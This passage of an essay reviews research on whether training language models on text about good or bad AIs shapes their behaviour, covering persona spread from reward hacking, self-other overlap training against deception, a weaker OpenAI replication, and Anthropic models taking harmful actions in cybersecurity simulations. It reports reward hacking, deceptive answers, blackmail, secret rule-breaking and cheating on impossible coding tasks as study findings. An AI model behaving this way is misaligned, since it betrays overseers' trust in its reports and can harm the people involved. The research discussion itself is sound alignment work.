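Training a model on text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect on its choices, even in unfamiliar scenarios. The effect of text about badly behaved AIs was small and didn't carry over to unfamiliar scenarios. After post-training, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about bad AIs also chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model.

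In these questions, the model chooses between two answers about what an AI assistant would do, so they measure something closer to self-prediction than to action. Tice and colleagues say they measure how the model predicts an assistant persona will behave. Text about AIs should affect such predictions, just as text about warehouse managers affects predictions about managers. The more interesting claim is that such text also affects what an agent does.

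The spread of bad behaviour from insecure code to wider conduct, described earlier, provides some evidence for that claim. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they eliminated the wider misconduct with pretraining-style documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. What the models had read about reward hacking therefore changed how learning to do it affected their other behaviour. This favours the persona explanation, which predicts that learning to reward hack won't lead a model to adopt a bad character's other traits if it doesn't associate reward hacking with such a character.

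### Does the network represent itself and others alike?

Researchers can also look inside a model for overlap between its reasoning about itself and its reasoning about others. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character may not know about something that has happened. Using probes, they could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed from the models' internal activity. Changing that activity along the directions they had found changed how well the models answered questions about the character's beliefs.

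The two perspectives were therefore separable inside the network, as they must be for a model to understand that a character is mistaken. "Self" in this study means what the model can infer from the whole story. The study doesn't show whether a model chooses its own action using the same features it uses to predict the character's.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to make their internal activity more alike across pairs of similar prompts, one about the model and one about somebody else. They reasoned that deceiving someone requires keeping one's own perspective separate from theirs. In a test where a model could send a burglar to the wrong room, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% for Mistral-7B and from 100% to 9.3% for Gemma 2 27B.

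That is a large effect from changing how a network represents self and other, but it may not be a change in values. A model that no longer distinguishes itself from Bob the burglar might name the room it would want to visit, which happens to be the honest answer. Telling a burglar where the valuables are also isn't obviously good conduct. Even if such training made a model's descriptions of managers predict its own choices, we would learn only about the trained model, not about how well the descriptions predicted its choices before training.

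### Where the training stops working

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much less encouraging results from training on documents about AIs. The researchers used 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues to train two copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one on documents about good AIs and the other on documents about bad AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

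On the original two-option questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more varied chat tests, the two copies that had read about AIs mostly scored alike, and both scored at least as well as the third. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the copy that had read about good AIs behaved better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the copy that had read about bad AIs did better. In agentic tests, including ones for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

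OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misconduct of either kind might make the subject more salient to the model, and so make good behaviour easier to learn later. That would explain why bad examples sometimes helped. The model was trained on only about 340 million tokens of these documents, far fewer than in the original experiment. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of training, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

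Anthropic got its more positive results with a different method. It trained models on documents describing Claude's own character and reasons, and then on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit survived reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, but they used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's model practised tasks unrelated to harmlessness. The findings are compatible, but they make it risky to assume that what a model learns from text about AIs will survive long training on unrelated tasks.

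Small changes in format can also matter. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat safety exercises, although the tools were of no use for the requests. Misconduct in the agentic tests then fell somewhat faster during training. An unused tool shouldn't have helped if the model was learning a rule about harm that it applied everywhere, so part of what it learned was apparently tied to what a conversation looks like.

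In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, and results from its recent models support Lindsey's view. The company has used the methods from that work on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the company scenarios. Yet its successor, Opus 4.6, took severely harmful actions in 21% of the cybersecurity simulations described earlier, which were built to provoke misconduct.

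In those simulations, the model had to notice the dilemma and work out the facts for itself, whereas a user who asks for advice has usually done both already. Training the warehouse model to give managers better advice might well improve what it does once it has recognised that the car seats are dangerous. But it would give the model little practice at opening the attachment, or at believing the report when forty orders are still waiting.
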